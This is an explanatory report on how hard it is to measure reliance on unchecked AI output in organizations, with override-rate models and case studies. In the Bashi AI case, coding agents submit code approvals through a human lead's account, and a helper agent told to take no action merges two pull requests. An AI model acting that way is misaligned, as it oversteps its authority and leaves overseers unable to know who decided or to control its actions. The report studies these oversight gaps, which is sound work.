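# Measuring how far organizations rely on AI output that nobody has checked

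## What does it mean for an organization to rely on AI output that nobody has checked?

Organizations use AI systems to draft letters, recommend decisions, summarize files and write code, often expecting an employee to review the result before it takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces the question of whether employees do so, and how carefully, through decades of research on people supervising machines in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

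An imaginary insurer's claims team handles 10,000 claims a month. For each claim, an AI system uses the claim form, photographs and customer's policy to draft a decision (pay, pay in part or refuse) and a letter giving the reasons. A handler can then edit the draft, reject it or press "approve", which sends the letter and any payment. Under the company's rules, the handler makes the decision. At the end of the month, the log contains 10,000 decisions, each with a handler's name beside it.

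Those names can stand for very different amounts of work. Suppose handlers opened the policy and compared it with the letter for 4,000 drafts, read only the letter for another 3,500, and sent the remaining 2,500 from the queue screen without opening them.

Unchecked output is AI output that goes into use without anyone examining it in a way that could have revealed an error. The 2,500 unopened drafts qualify. Whether the other 3,500 do depends on the error. A handler who reads only the letter can spot a wrong name or a bad sum, but not a refusal based on a flood exclusion that the policy does not contain. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a similar case in which the reviewer was an AI system. An AI assistant had used three retrieved passages to answer a user's question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and its answer was wrong. The reviewing system flagged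 the answer only when it also had the three passages. A figure for unchecked output therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of error. The claims team has 2,500 unchecked drafts if the concern is a wrong name and 6,000 if it is a misread policy.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish attempting to verify a response from succeeding, and distinguish both from reliance, which they define as whether the response affects the user's decision. A handler who compares the letter with the policy but overlooks the missing exclusion has still checked the letter, though unsuccessfully. Training or a better screen might help that handler, whereas one who never opens the file may not have time.

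The broader notion is de facto reliance, which means acting on AI output in practice, whatever the rules say about who decides. When 2,500 drafts go out unopened, the AI system has in effect settled 2,500 claims, even though the rules give it no authority to settle any. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) points out that reliance is a behavior and so differs from trust, which is an attitude. A handler who distrusts the system may still approve its drafts because the queue is long. Reliance also differs from agreement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that a simple count of accepted output includes both people who followed the AI and people who had reached the same answer themselves.

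None of this is visible from outside, so measuring it requires an indicator, something observable that helps to estimate a quantity nobody can observe directly. Validity is the degree to which an indicator tracks that quantity. The insurer's approval log has almost no validity as an indicator of checking, since it would look the same if every handler read everything or nothing. Some more promising indicators also fall short. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that users' satisfaction and confidence are not sufficient proxies for appropriate reliance, and that the accuracy of final decisions is only an indirect proxy for verification. For example, if 97% of the claims team's drafts are right, the team will get 97% of its decisions right even if it checks nothing.

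### Dependence is a separate quantity

An organization depends on AI if it could not do the work to the same standard without it. An organization can depend on AI and still check its output, or use unchecked output without depending on AI.

The claims team could check every AI draft and still depend on the AI to keep up with its claims. If the team has eight handlers who each work 140 hours a month, it has 1,120 hours in all. If fully comparing a letter with the policy takes six minutes, the team can check all 10,000 drafts in 1,000 hours. But if deciding a claim from scratch takes half an hour, 10,000 claims would take 5,000 hours. Without the AI, the team would finish 2,240 claims and leave the rest waiting.

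Suppose the AI also writes a one-paragraph summary at the top of each file. Handlers glance at it and act on it, but never compare it with the documents. The output is unchecked, but the organization depends on it only slightly, because handlers worked without summaries until last year and could do so again tomorrow with little disruption.

Software developers' accounts show a similar split. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. Most said they would not be comfortable putting AI-written code into production without human review. Yet when asked what would happen if the tools were unavailable one morning, 45 described slower or harder work, while 35 expected little or no effect, including one who would go back to Google and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

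Whether the 45 count as dependent depends on whether "to the same standard" includes meeting a deadline. If it does, as it would for an insurer that must reply to customers within a fixed time, slower work can fall short of the standard. If a late answer is as good as a prompt one, they are not dependent. The survey recorded people's predictions, which can be tested only when the tool is taken away or lost. It was not designed to estimate how common each answer is in the profession.

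### A person, a test and a second AI

So far "check" has meant a person reading the output. Organizations also run automated tests on AI output, and increasingly have a second AI system review the work of the first. In the claims team, an automated test might confirm that the payment is below the policy limit and that the policy was in force on the day of the loss. A second AI might compare the letter with the policy wording. Each kind of check looks for different errors, so counting them all as "checked" would hide which errors the output was checked for.

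The best evidence about tests comes from software. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain the code of established open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had already passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each change. The technology news site The Decoder reports that there were 296 AI contributions, and that the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Passing the tests was therefore a poor guide to the maintainers' verdict, though the rejected code was not necessarily broken, since a maintainer can turn away working code for other faults.

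People and AI reviewers also comment on different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks. Formatting made up 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of the humans'. Remarks that something was missing made up 5.4% and 24.6%. Where a human and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the human caught a concern the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases. In a separate trial, three AI reviewers received the same changes as the human reviewers had, along with the full project, and the best of them raised 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns the humans had raised. The trial counted only those concerns, so an AI reviewer got no credit for finding a fault that the people had overlooked. Instruction files also suit human judgment unusually well, because no test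 can show whether a rule should exist. The contrast is milder for ordinary code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers concentrated on defects and improvements, while people also asked what the code was for, discussed tests and passed on knowledge.

Another weakness of a second AI is that it may share the first one's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors coincide, and more so when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options per question, chance alone would produce a match about 33% of the time.

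Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether using a different model as a reviewer catches more errors, using 30 pieces of AI-written code and text with 150 deliberately inserted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. Two reviews by that other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come more from a better reviewer than from an independent one. Newer models have since surpassed the ones Song used and may find more. Even so, a log could have listed this material as "reviewed by two AI systems" when the two had missed more than 40% of the errors.

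By contrast, *The End of Code Review (2026)* argues that coding agents now serve every usual purpose of code review at least as well as people do. It also argues that human review of AI-written code has become a rubber stamp, because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the findings on instruction files. The second may well be true in many teams. If so, that is another reason to keep the tallies separate, because the tally of human approvals would be the least informative.

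In the definition of unchecked output, "anyone" means a person, so a draft approved only by software counts as unchecked. Its risk still differs from that of a draft that nothing has examined, so the claims team should record which tests and AI reviews each draft went through.

### When accepting without a check is reasonable

A low count of checks is not in itself a sign of failure. The standard that researchers apply is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance and rejecting correct output is under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. The outcomes, as shares of all trials, were these:

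| | AI advice correct | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted it | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Person overrode it | 20.8% | 9.7% |

The participants relied appropriately in 63.9% of trials (54.2 plus 9.7). If they had accepted all the advice, they would have scored 75%. They rejected some wrong advice, but they also rejected twice as much correct advice. Professionals judging cases in their own field might do better. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of this kind and found that 20 of them used novices as subjects.

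Raees and Papangelis also describe a problem that matters more in an office than in a laboratory. If a handler would have refused a claim anyway and the AI's draft refuses it too, approving the draft doesn't show whether the handler can tell good advice from bad. Most experiments avoid this problem by recording people's own answers before they see the AI's. The claims team has no such record, because the draft arrives before the handler has thought about the claim.

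Checking also takes time. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which people weighed the benefits and drawbacks of verifying an AI's output before deciding whether to do it. Reading every letter that merely acknowledges receipt of a claim would be a poor use of the handlers' time, while a refused $40,000 claim deserves a ten-minute check. Trying to check everything can also fail. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes with 82 AI-graded student answers, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

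A sensible decision to skip a check and a thoughtless one look the same in a record of clicks. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) studied employees who used an AI assistant for personnel questions. Some did not open the sources behind an answer because the answer was good enough for their purpose. Others did not open them because they trusted the approved company platform that the answer came through.

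### Scale, and reliance by habit

Surveys of AI use give a rough idea of how much work could involve unchecked AI output. A Gallup poll found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week or more, and 16% daily. The share is much smaller when measured in hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a national tracker's estimate that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all working hours in May.

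The measured share of businesses using AI is lower than the share of employees using it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the same survey's latest figure by early December at 25.0%, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. All of these figures measure use, not how much of the output anyone examined.

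Gallup's figures also suggest that organizations have adopted AI faster than they have planned for it. While 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI into its practices, only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. An organization may have a plan that its staff have not heard about, but those staff cannot be following it.

The claims team could gradually stop checking the AI's drafts. In the first month the handlers open every policy because the system is new. The drafts turn out to be good, and by autumn the handlers make most approvals from the queue screen without opening the policy. Two handlers leave, and the manager does not replace them because the queue is short. The insurer never formally decided to settle claims by AI. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organization has to name people, train them and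 give them the means to intervene. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. The insurer still has a handler's name on every decision, but it may have no plan for when the system goes down and no one responsible for noticing if an update makes the drafts worse.

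## Why is dependence harder to measure than delegated authority or access rights?

An auditor might ask the insurer what its AI system is allowed to decide, what the system is able to do, and how much the claims team depends on it. The insurer can answer the first two questions from its files, but not the third.

Formal delegation, a written grant of decision authority to an automated system, determines what the AI may decide. If the board had let the AI settle windscreen claims below $500 on its own, the minutes would record the date and the limit, and the auditor could count such grants. Here the count is zero, because the rules leave every decision to a handler.

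Access rights are the accounts, credentials and permissions that let the AI act. The claims AI can read policies and photographs and save drafts, but it cannot send a letter or make a payment. These rights are settings in a computer system, so an administrator can export the whole list in an afternoon, often with who granted each permission and when.

Dependence isn't recorded in a file the way delegations and access rights are, because handlers can stop opening policies without anyone signing anything. The insurer can have no delegations and narrow access rights while 2,500 drafts a month go out unopened. It could also delegate a task without depending on the system that does it, for example if the board formally let an AI sort the incoming mail but a clerk could sort the same mail by hand in an hour.

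Knowing who is responsible does not help much in measuring dependence either. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) separates endorsement, the clear acceptance of a particular piece of work, from accountability for that work afterwards. A team can be accountable for computer code that no person clearly approved. Likewise, the people named beside the insurer's 10,000 decisions can be accountable for decisions that no one clearly approved.

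### What the log leaves out

Logs record actions, so they don't directly show when someone has failed to check AI output. The insurer could have its software record whether a handler opened the policy, but this would miss other ways of checking, such as recalling the standard policy from memory or asking a colleague.

A reviewer who reads an AI draft carefully and finds no errors leaves the same record as one who approves it unread. Suppose two handlers each approve 20 draft letters, but only one reads them and checks each against its policy. If the AI is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, there is a 54% chance (0.97 to the power of 20) that none of the 20 drafts contains an error. The careful handler then has nothing to correct, and the two records match. The problem gets worse as the AI improves. At 99.5% accuracy, even a batch of 100 drafts has a 61% chance of being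 free of errors.

The finished letter reveals little more than the log about whether anyone checked it. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) describes "effort opacity", in which a piece of work no longer shows how much its author engaged with it. The study analyzed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, conducted by an AI interviewer for the AI company Anthropic. In 82.4% of the cases that concerned how much labor a piece of work reflected, people obscured the answer or let it stay obscure. They resisted doing so in 5.5%. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project. A language model sorted the interviews into these categories. Because the study concerns how people present their work, the percentages don't measure how often people check AI output. Van Nuenen and colleagues also point out that labor can shift out of sight into prompting,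 checking and repair, so a polished letter could have had an hour of scrutiny or none.

Dependence is also hard to measure because human and AI work end up in the same document. A handler might rewrite the greeting of a refusal letter, add a paragraph about hotel costs and leave the AI's reading of the policy unchanged. Software that looks only at the final text cannot separate the contributions. As *Humanly* (2026) explains, a detector can estimate whether a text looks AI-generated, but it cannot tell whether an AI polished a human draft or a person polished an AI draft.

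Keeping the prompts does not solve the problem of measuring dependence. One family of methods gives a person more credit for a text when their prompt makes the text easier to predict. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, defeated such a method by telling the model to copy a few random identifiers from the prompt into its article. The method gives heavy credit for rare strings that the prompt makes predictable, regardless of their meaning. With the identifiers in place, an article requested by title alone scored as more human than one whose prompt supplied the key ideas. The same articles could average 85% or 15% human depending only on which prompt was on record.

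Even if the insurer knew exactly which parts of a document the AI wrote, it would not know whether anyone had checked them. The handler may have left the AI's paragraph about the flood exclusion unchanged after checking it against the policy and finding it right, or may never have read that far.

### Use that the employer cannot see

All of this assumes that the insurer knows which AI its staff use, but employees also use AI tools of their own. Researchers call this shadow AI, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), following earlier work, defines as the use of AI systems outside an organization's approved governance.

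Estimates of how common unapproved AI use is vary widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten of 25,000 UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* cites Microsoft research which found that 71% of UK employees had used tools that their employer had not approved. Both figures may be right, because a tool can lack approval without being banned. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,250 office workers at large companies in four countries, 66% of whom had used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it. The survey was conducted for the software vendor PagerDuty, whose article recommends platforms with built-in governance, so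 the company has an interest in the problem looking large.

People also keep quiet about use that breaks no rule. *Third of workers coy about revealing their use of AI, says survey* (Booth, 2025) reports an Ipsos poll of more than 1,500 British workers, 33% of whom said they did not discuss their use of AI with their bosses. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 57% of employees who used AI at work said they had avoided revealing it or had presented AI-generated content as their own. Interviewees in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) worried that colleagues would think less of them for using AI. The same worry may cause surveys to understate AI use. The University of Chicago describes a study in which about 60% of students said they used AI, while the reported figure for their peers was 90%.

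Employers can look for hidden use on their own networks. Cyberhaven, a security firm that tracks data movement inside hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees reached AI tools through personal accounts. But network monitoring doesn't cover a phone that uses its own connection. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in Claims Journal, says employers don't necessarily have the evidence when staff use their own ChatGPT accounts on their mobiles.

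Hidden chatbot use could barely change the insurer's overall figure and still be badly misleading about one kind of work. Suppose the handlers also answer 1,000 complaints a month, a task that the company's AI system does not cover. They draft 400 of the replies with chatbots on their phones and send 300 of those without reading them properly. Counting the 400 drafts raises unchecked output only from 2,500 out of 10,000 AI drafts (25%) to 2,800 out of 10,400 (27%). But the insurer's records list all 1,000 replies as human work, when 30% of them are unchecked AI text. In a different office, counting hidden use could lower the unchecked share, since someone who fears discovery has a good reason to read the chatbot's draft closely.

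### Slow growth and a missing comparison

Unlike a permission, reliance usually builds up too slowly to have a start date. Suppose the share of drafts that handlers approve without checking rises by two percentage points a month, from 1% in the first month to 25% a year later. If a manager watched handlers deal with a random 100 drafts each month, the margin of error by the end of that year would be about eight points either way, too wide to detect the latest two-point rise. The rise over the whole year would be clear, but only if the manager had also taken a sample in the first month, when nobody saw a reason to. Handlers would probably also check more drafts while a manager was watching, so the samples would understate their reliance.

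Surveys also need an early baseline. The University of Melbourne and KPMG could trace the growth of AI use in 17 countries, from 54% of employees in 2022 to 67% in 2024, because they first asked before most companies had adopted it. Few organizations have a similar record of how their staff checked AI drafts two years ago.

Those obstacles hide what people do with AI output. Dependence adds another because it concerns what would happen without the AI. Let S₁ be the standard of work the claims team reaches this month with the system, and S₀ the standard the same team would reach this month without it. Dependence concerns the gap, S₁ − S₀, but the insurer observes only S₁. Last year's results, from before the team had the system, are a poor substitute for S₀ because two handlers have since left and the rest are out of practice at deciding claims from scratch.

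Researchers who try to observe S₀ directly now have trouble finding volunteers. In February, METR (2026) described a new experiment on how much AI tools speed up software developers, which required participants to do some of their work without AI. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR thinks their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too small. It also reports other problems with the data, including a cut in participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The refusals suggest that a comparison can lose the people who would find it hardest to give up the tool.

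Asking employees whether they depend on AI is easier than testing it. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 43% said they had at least sometimes felt unable to complete their work without AI. As with the developers who imagined a morning without their tools, nobody tested whether these employees could work without it.

### Who approved the code at Bashi AI?

Software companies can have these problems too, even though their tools record so much. Programmers propose a change as a pull request, which merges into the shared code once someone accepts it. A merge alone is weak evidence of review, since many AI-written pull requests in public repositories get none, as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes. Many teams therefore require a second person's approval, and the platform records which account gave it.

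*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the value of such a record at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Manji is the company's technical lead and works with two engineers and many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its controls over systems and data. As evidence that it controlled changes to its product, it planned to show that someone other than the author had approved each change on GitHub, which hosts its code.

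The agents had no GitHub accounts. Manji's sessions used Manji's login, and one of their jobs was to review the engineers' pull requests and submit approvals. GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary one from Manji, the technical lead.

To find out how often this happened, Manji combined GitHub's records with the saved transcripts of about 2,240 agent sessions. Manji searched the transcripts for commands that the agents issued to approve or merge a pull request, and matched each to the event that followed on GitHub, within ten minutes for a direct command or four hours for a script that waits for tests to finish. In a hand check of 15 approval matches and 15 merge matches, one merge match was wrong.

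Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main version of the code, excluding routine updates by an automated bot. All 263 satisfied the rule, because each had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's, both for the exact version merged. An engineer's account approved 192 of them. The other 71, or 27%, had an approval only from the lead's account. Over a slightly longer period, starting on 28 September, the lead's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted all 86 approvals. In 57 of the 71 merges, the change also carried an agent's marker. These were recorded as one colleague reviewing another, although an agent had worked on the code and an agent had submitted the approval.

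Someone may have checked some or all of those 71 changes. Some of the approvals passed on a decision that Manji had already made, and Manji left others to the agents. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which were which, so agents alone could have decided anywhere from none to all 71.

Manji sets out what each source can establish about a change that went through the lead's account:

| Step | What establishes it | What remains unknown |
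|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Agent markers; the opening command in the transcripts | How much an agent wrote |
| Reviewing the code | The agent's review in the transcripts; the engineers' survey answers | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent session decided |
| Submitting the approval | GitHub (which account); transcripts (which session) | |
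| Carrying out the merge | GitHub (which account); transcripts (which session or script) | On whose instruction |

There is good evidence for the steps in which a person or system issued a command, but none for the decision, which the approval rule exists to secure.

The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts weren't purely human either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so he asked the engineers how they worked. One explained that review agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, and then the engineer checks the findings and decides what to post. This engineer rated the statement "I've read and understood every changed line" three out of five, and the other rated it four. The first engineer had already approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone first make a particular fix. GitHub has no category for conditional approval, so it recorded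 two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

Bashi AI is one small firm, and the 263 merges cover two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to write down, manages both of the engineers who answered the questions, and wrote the paper with an AI's help. No outside auditor has looked at the evidence. The figure at other companies could therefore be far lower or higher than 27%. The gap in the record should exist at many other firms, because it arises wherever agents act through people's accounts. Most firms would also know less than Bashi AI does, because Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, and without them all 263 merges would have looked alike.

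### Lists of permissions mislead too

Delegations and access rights are harder to measure than they appear from the insurer's files. A list of permissions shows what an AI could do, but the AI may never use some of them. If the insurer's AI had permission to release payments but its software never used it, a count of access rights would overstate the AI's role. Settings also change over time, as when an administrator grants extra access for a test and forgets to remove it. Manji could see only GitHub's current protection settings, and had to reconstruct the earlier ones from a change log and the agents' transcripts.

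Written limits on an agent's authority can be just as unreliable. In August, an agent session at Bashi AI started a helper agent for a research task, with explicit instructions to report back and take no action. The helper merged two pull requests, which the team discovered through a routine query. The account it used still had permission to merge, so an auditor who read only the instructions would have misjudged what the helper could do.

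Inventories also miss tools that employees bring themselves. Fortune (2025) reports a study in which 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI language models, while staff at more than 90% regularly used personal ones. The study was small (interviews at 52 organizations and survey responses from 153 senior leaders), but a gap that large would make a list of licenses a poor guide to access.

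The difference is partly one of degree, because some of the obstacles to measuring reliance are gaps in record-keeping that an organization could narrow. Manji could have noted who made each decision. The insurer could log which documents a handler opens, and *Humanly* argues for tools that record how a text was produced, because they give more relevant evidence than a detector run on the finished version.

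But an error in a list of permissions is usually easier to correct. Even if the list is wrong, an administrator can test whether the system currently grants a permission by attempting the action. A past decision that nobody recorded cannot be tested this way, and Manji accepts that the ones at Bashi AI cannot be recovered. Better logs would not show whether a handler who opened the policy understood the exclusion clause, or how the claims team would cope next month without the system. To learn either, the insurer would have to run a trial, such as slipping a wrong draft into the queue or switching the AI off for a day.

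## What do override and edit rates show?

The insurer's claims software already counts how often handlers reject the AI's drafts, so no trial is needed to measure this. If handlers rejected 200 of last month's 10,000 drafts, their override rate, the share of AI outputs that a reviewer rejects or reverses, was 2%. A rate that low could mean that the AI is nearly always right or that hardly anyone reads the drafts.

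### Two teams with the same override rate

Handlers reject some drafts because they are wrong and others by mistake. Let e be the AI error rate, the share of drafts that are wrong before review. Let d be the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that handlers stop or correct, and let f be the false override rate, the share of correct drafts that they wrongly reject. Wrong drafts that handlers catch then make up e × d of all drafts, and correct drafts that they reject make up (1 − e) × f. The override rate, r, is the sum:

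r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The insurer cares more about escaped errors, the wrong drafts that pass review and go out. As a share of all drafts, they come to:

escape rate = e·(1 − d)

The log gives the insurer r but not e, d or f, and many combinations of the three produce the same r. Here are two, for 10,000 drafts:

| | Careful team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 2% | 10% |
| Catch rate (d) | 90% | 10% |
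| False override rate (f) | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Wrong drafts caught | 180 | 100 |
| Correct drafts rejected | about 20 | about 100 |
| Override rate (r) | 2% | 2% |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 900 |

The inattentive team lets through 45 times as many errors, and a manager who compared the two override rates would see no difference.

A catch rate of 10% is low, but experiments have produced rates not far above it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%. When it was right, both groups were correct about 80% of the time. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, probably more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. Human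 review can also work well. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The formulas leave out the errors that reviewers add. A handler who rejects a correct draft may replace it with a wrong decision, and Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. Some of the inattentive team's 100 mistaken rejections could therefore add to its 900 escaped errors.

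They also depend on every draft being either right or wrong, which does not hold for judgment calls. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. Where several answers are reasonable, accepting the agent's choice is not an escaped error, but the agent has still influenced the outcome. The insurer would face the same problem with a disputed claim that one good handler would pay in full and another in part.

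### A minimum for escaped errors

The override rate becomes more useful once the insurer knows e from another source, such as a specialist who decides a random sample of claims independently. Handlers cannot have caught more wrong drafts than they rejected, so e·d is at most r. The escape rate, e − e·d, is therefore at least e − r.

Suppose the specialist finds that 10% of drafts are wrong, while handlers reject 2%. Then at least 8% of drafts, or 800 a month, went out wrong, and handlers caught at most 20% of the wrong drafts (2% divided by 10%). The AI produced 1,000 wrong drafts in total, so between 800 and 1,000 went out. The width of that range equals the number of overrides, so a lower override rate gives a tighter estimate of how many wrong drafts went out.

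The bound can show that review is poor, but not that it is good. For the careful team it is 2% − 2% = 0, which rules nothing out because the number of escaped errors can't be below zero. The bound is also only as reliable as the estimate of e. If the specialist decides 400 claims and disagrees with 40 of the drafts, the estimate is 10%, give or take about three percentage points. If e is 7%, the minimum number of escaped errors drops from 800 to 500.

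The estimate of e also depends on what counts as wrong. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts turned up one invented passage, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and six omissions. Counting only the invention puts the error rate at 2%, and counting the omissions too could raise it to 14%. Yet when six physicians wrote the notes for the omission cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item. (Five of the six removed the invented passage from their AI-assisted notes. The least experienced did not.)

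### Very low and very high rates

From 2014, a computer system in Polish employment offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. If the system gave 5% of people the wrong profile, the bound implies that at least 4.4% of people kept a wrong one. The error rate e would be hard to establish here, though, because a profile was a judgment about how ready someone was for work. Clerks could also have reached a different profile by recording an answer differently, which would not have counted as an override.

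By contrast, clinicians often override drug-safety alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, usually using fixed rules rather than AI. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts.

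A high override rate does not necessarily show that doctors are thinking for themselves, because many overrides are mistakes. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%. The researchers rated 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. If that sample was typical, clinicians rightly dismissed about 28% of all alerts and wrongly dismissed about 25%. People who see many irrelevant warnings can get into the habit of dismissing them without examining the case, much as handlers who see many good drafts can get into the habit of approving them without examining the case.

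### Skill and strictness

A reviewer who rejects many outputs may be good at spotting errors or merely quick to reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people tell a signal from noise, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

In this model, the handler forms an impression of how sound each draft is. Correct drafts seem sounder on average, but some wrong drafts seem sounder than some correct ones. The handler accepts every draft whose apparent soundness is above a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong drafts, and bias describes where the handler has set the threshold.

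*Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates both from how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. For the handlers, those rates are 1 − f and 1 − d. The standard formulas are:

sensitivity = z(1 − f) − z(1 − d)

bias = −½ [z(1 − f) + z(1 − d)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A bias of zero means the handler is as likely to accept a wrong draft as to reject a correct one, and a negative bias means the handler leans toward accepting. The careful team has a sensitivity of about 4.2 and a bias of −0.8. The inattentive team has a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a bias of −1.8, so it is worse at telling good drafts from bad and more inclined to approve any draft.

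Suppose the manager of the inattentive team sends an email demanding more vigilance. Handlers lower their threshold for rejecting drafts until they catch half of the wrong ones, but they get no better at telling which drafts are wrong. Their sensitivity is still 1.0, so they now also reject about 16% of the correct drafts, or roughly 1,400, up from 100. Escaped errors fall from 900 to 500, and the override rate rises from 2% to 19%. The manager might mistake the higher override rate for a sign that the handlers' judgment has improved.

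Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection also depends on how detectable the errors are, not only on the person's ability. A handler who sees only the letter can catch a bad sum but not an invented exclusion, so the insurer would need separate values of d and f for different kinds of error, and an override log contains neither.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Software companies can calculate approval rates on a far larger scale. Until August, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts on several subscription tiers. It also reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work.

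Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone cannot establish that, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as the company acknowledges. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces manual approval. Stronger evidence comes from its separate experiment, in which most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command planted among the prompts.

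The gap between the rejection rates for prompts and plans could arise even if users checked both equally carefully. Under the formula, a user who catches 90% of unwanted proposals of either kind and mistakenly rejects 1% of good ones would reject 3% of prompts if about 2% of the commands were unwanted, and 39% of plans if 43% of the plans were. Plans may well go against users' wishes more often than commands do. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user might reject a sound plan just to change what gets built. Differences in attention could still explain part of the gap, but the two rejection rates aren't enough to tell how much.

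The 97% also covers only the commands that produced a prompt. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. If 400 of 1,000 commands run without a prompt and the user rejects 3% of the other 600, the user has stopped 18 commands, or 1.8% of the total. The insurer would have the same problem if it sent some letters automatically and calculated its override rate only from the rest.

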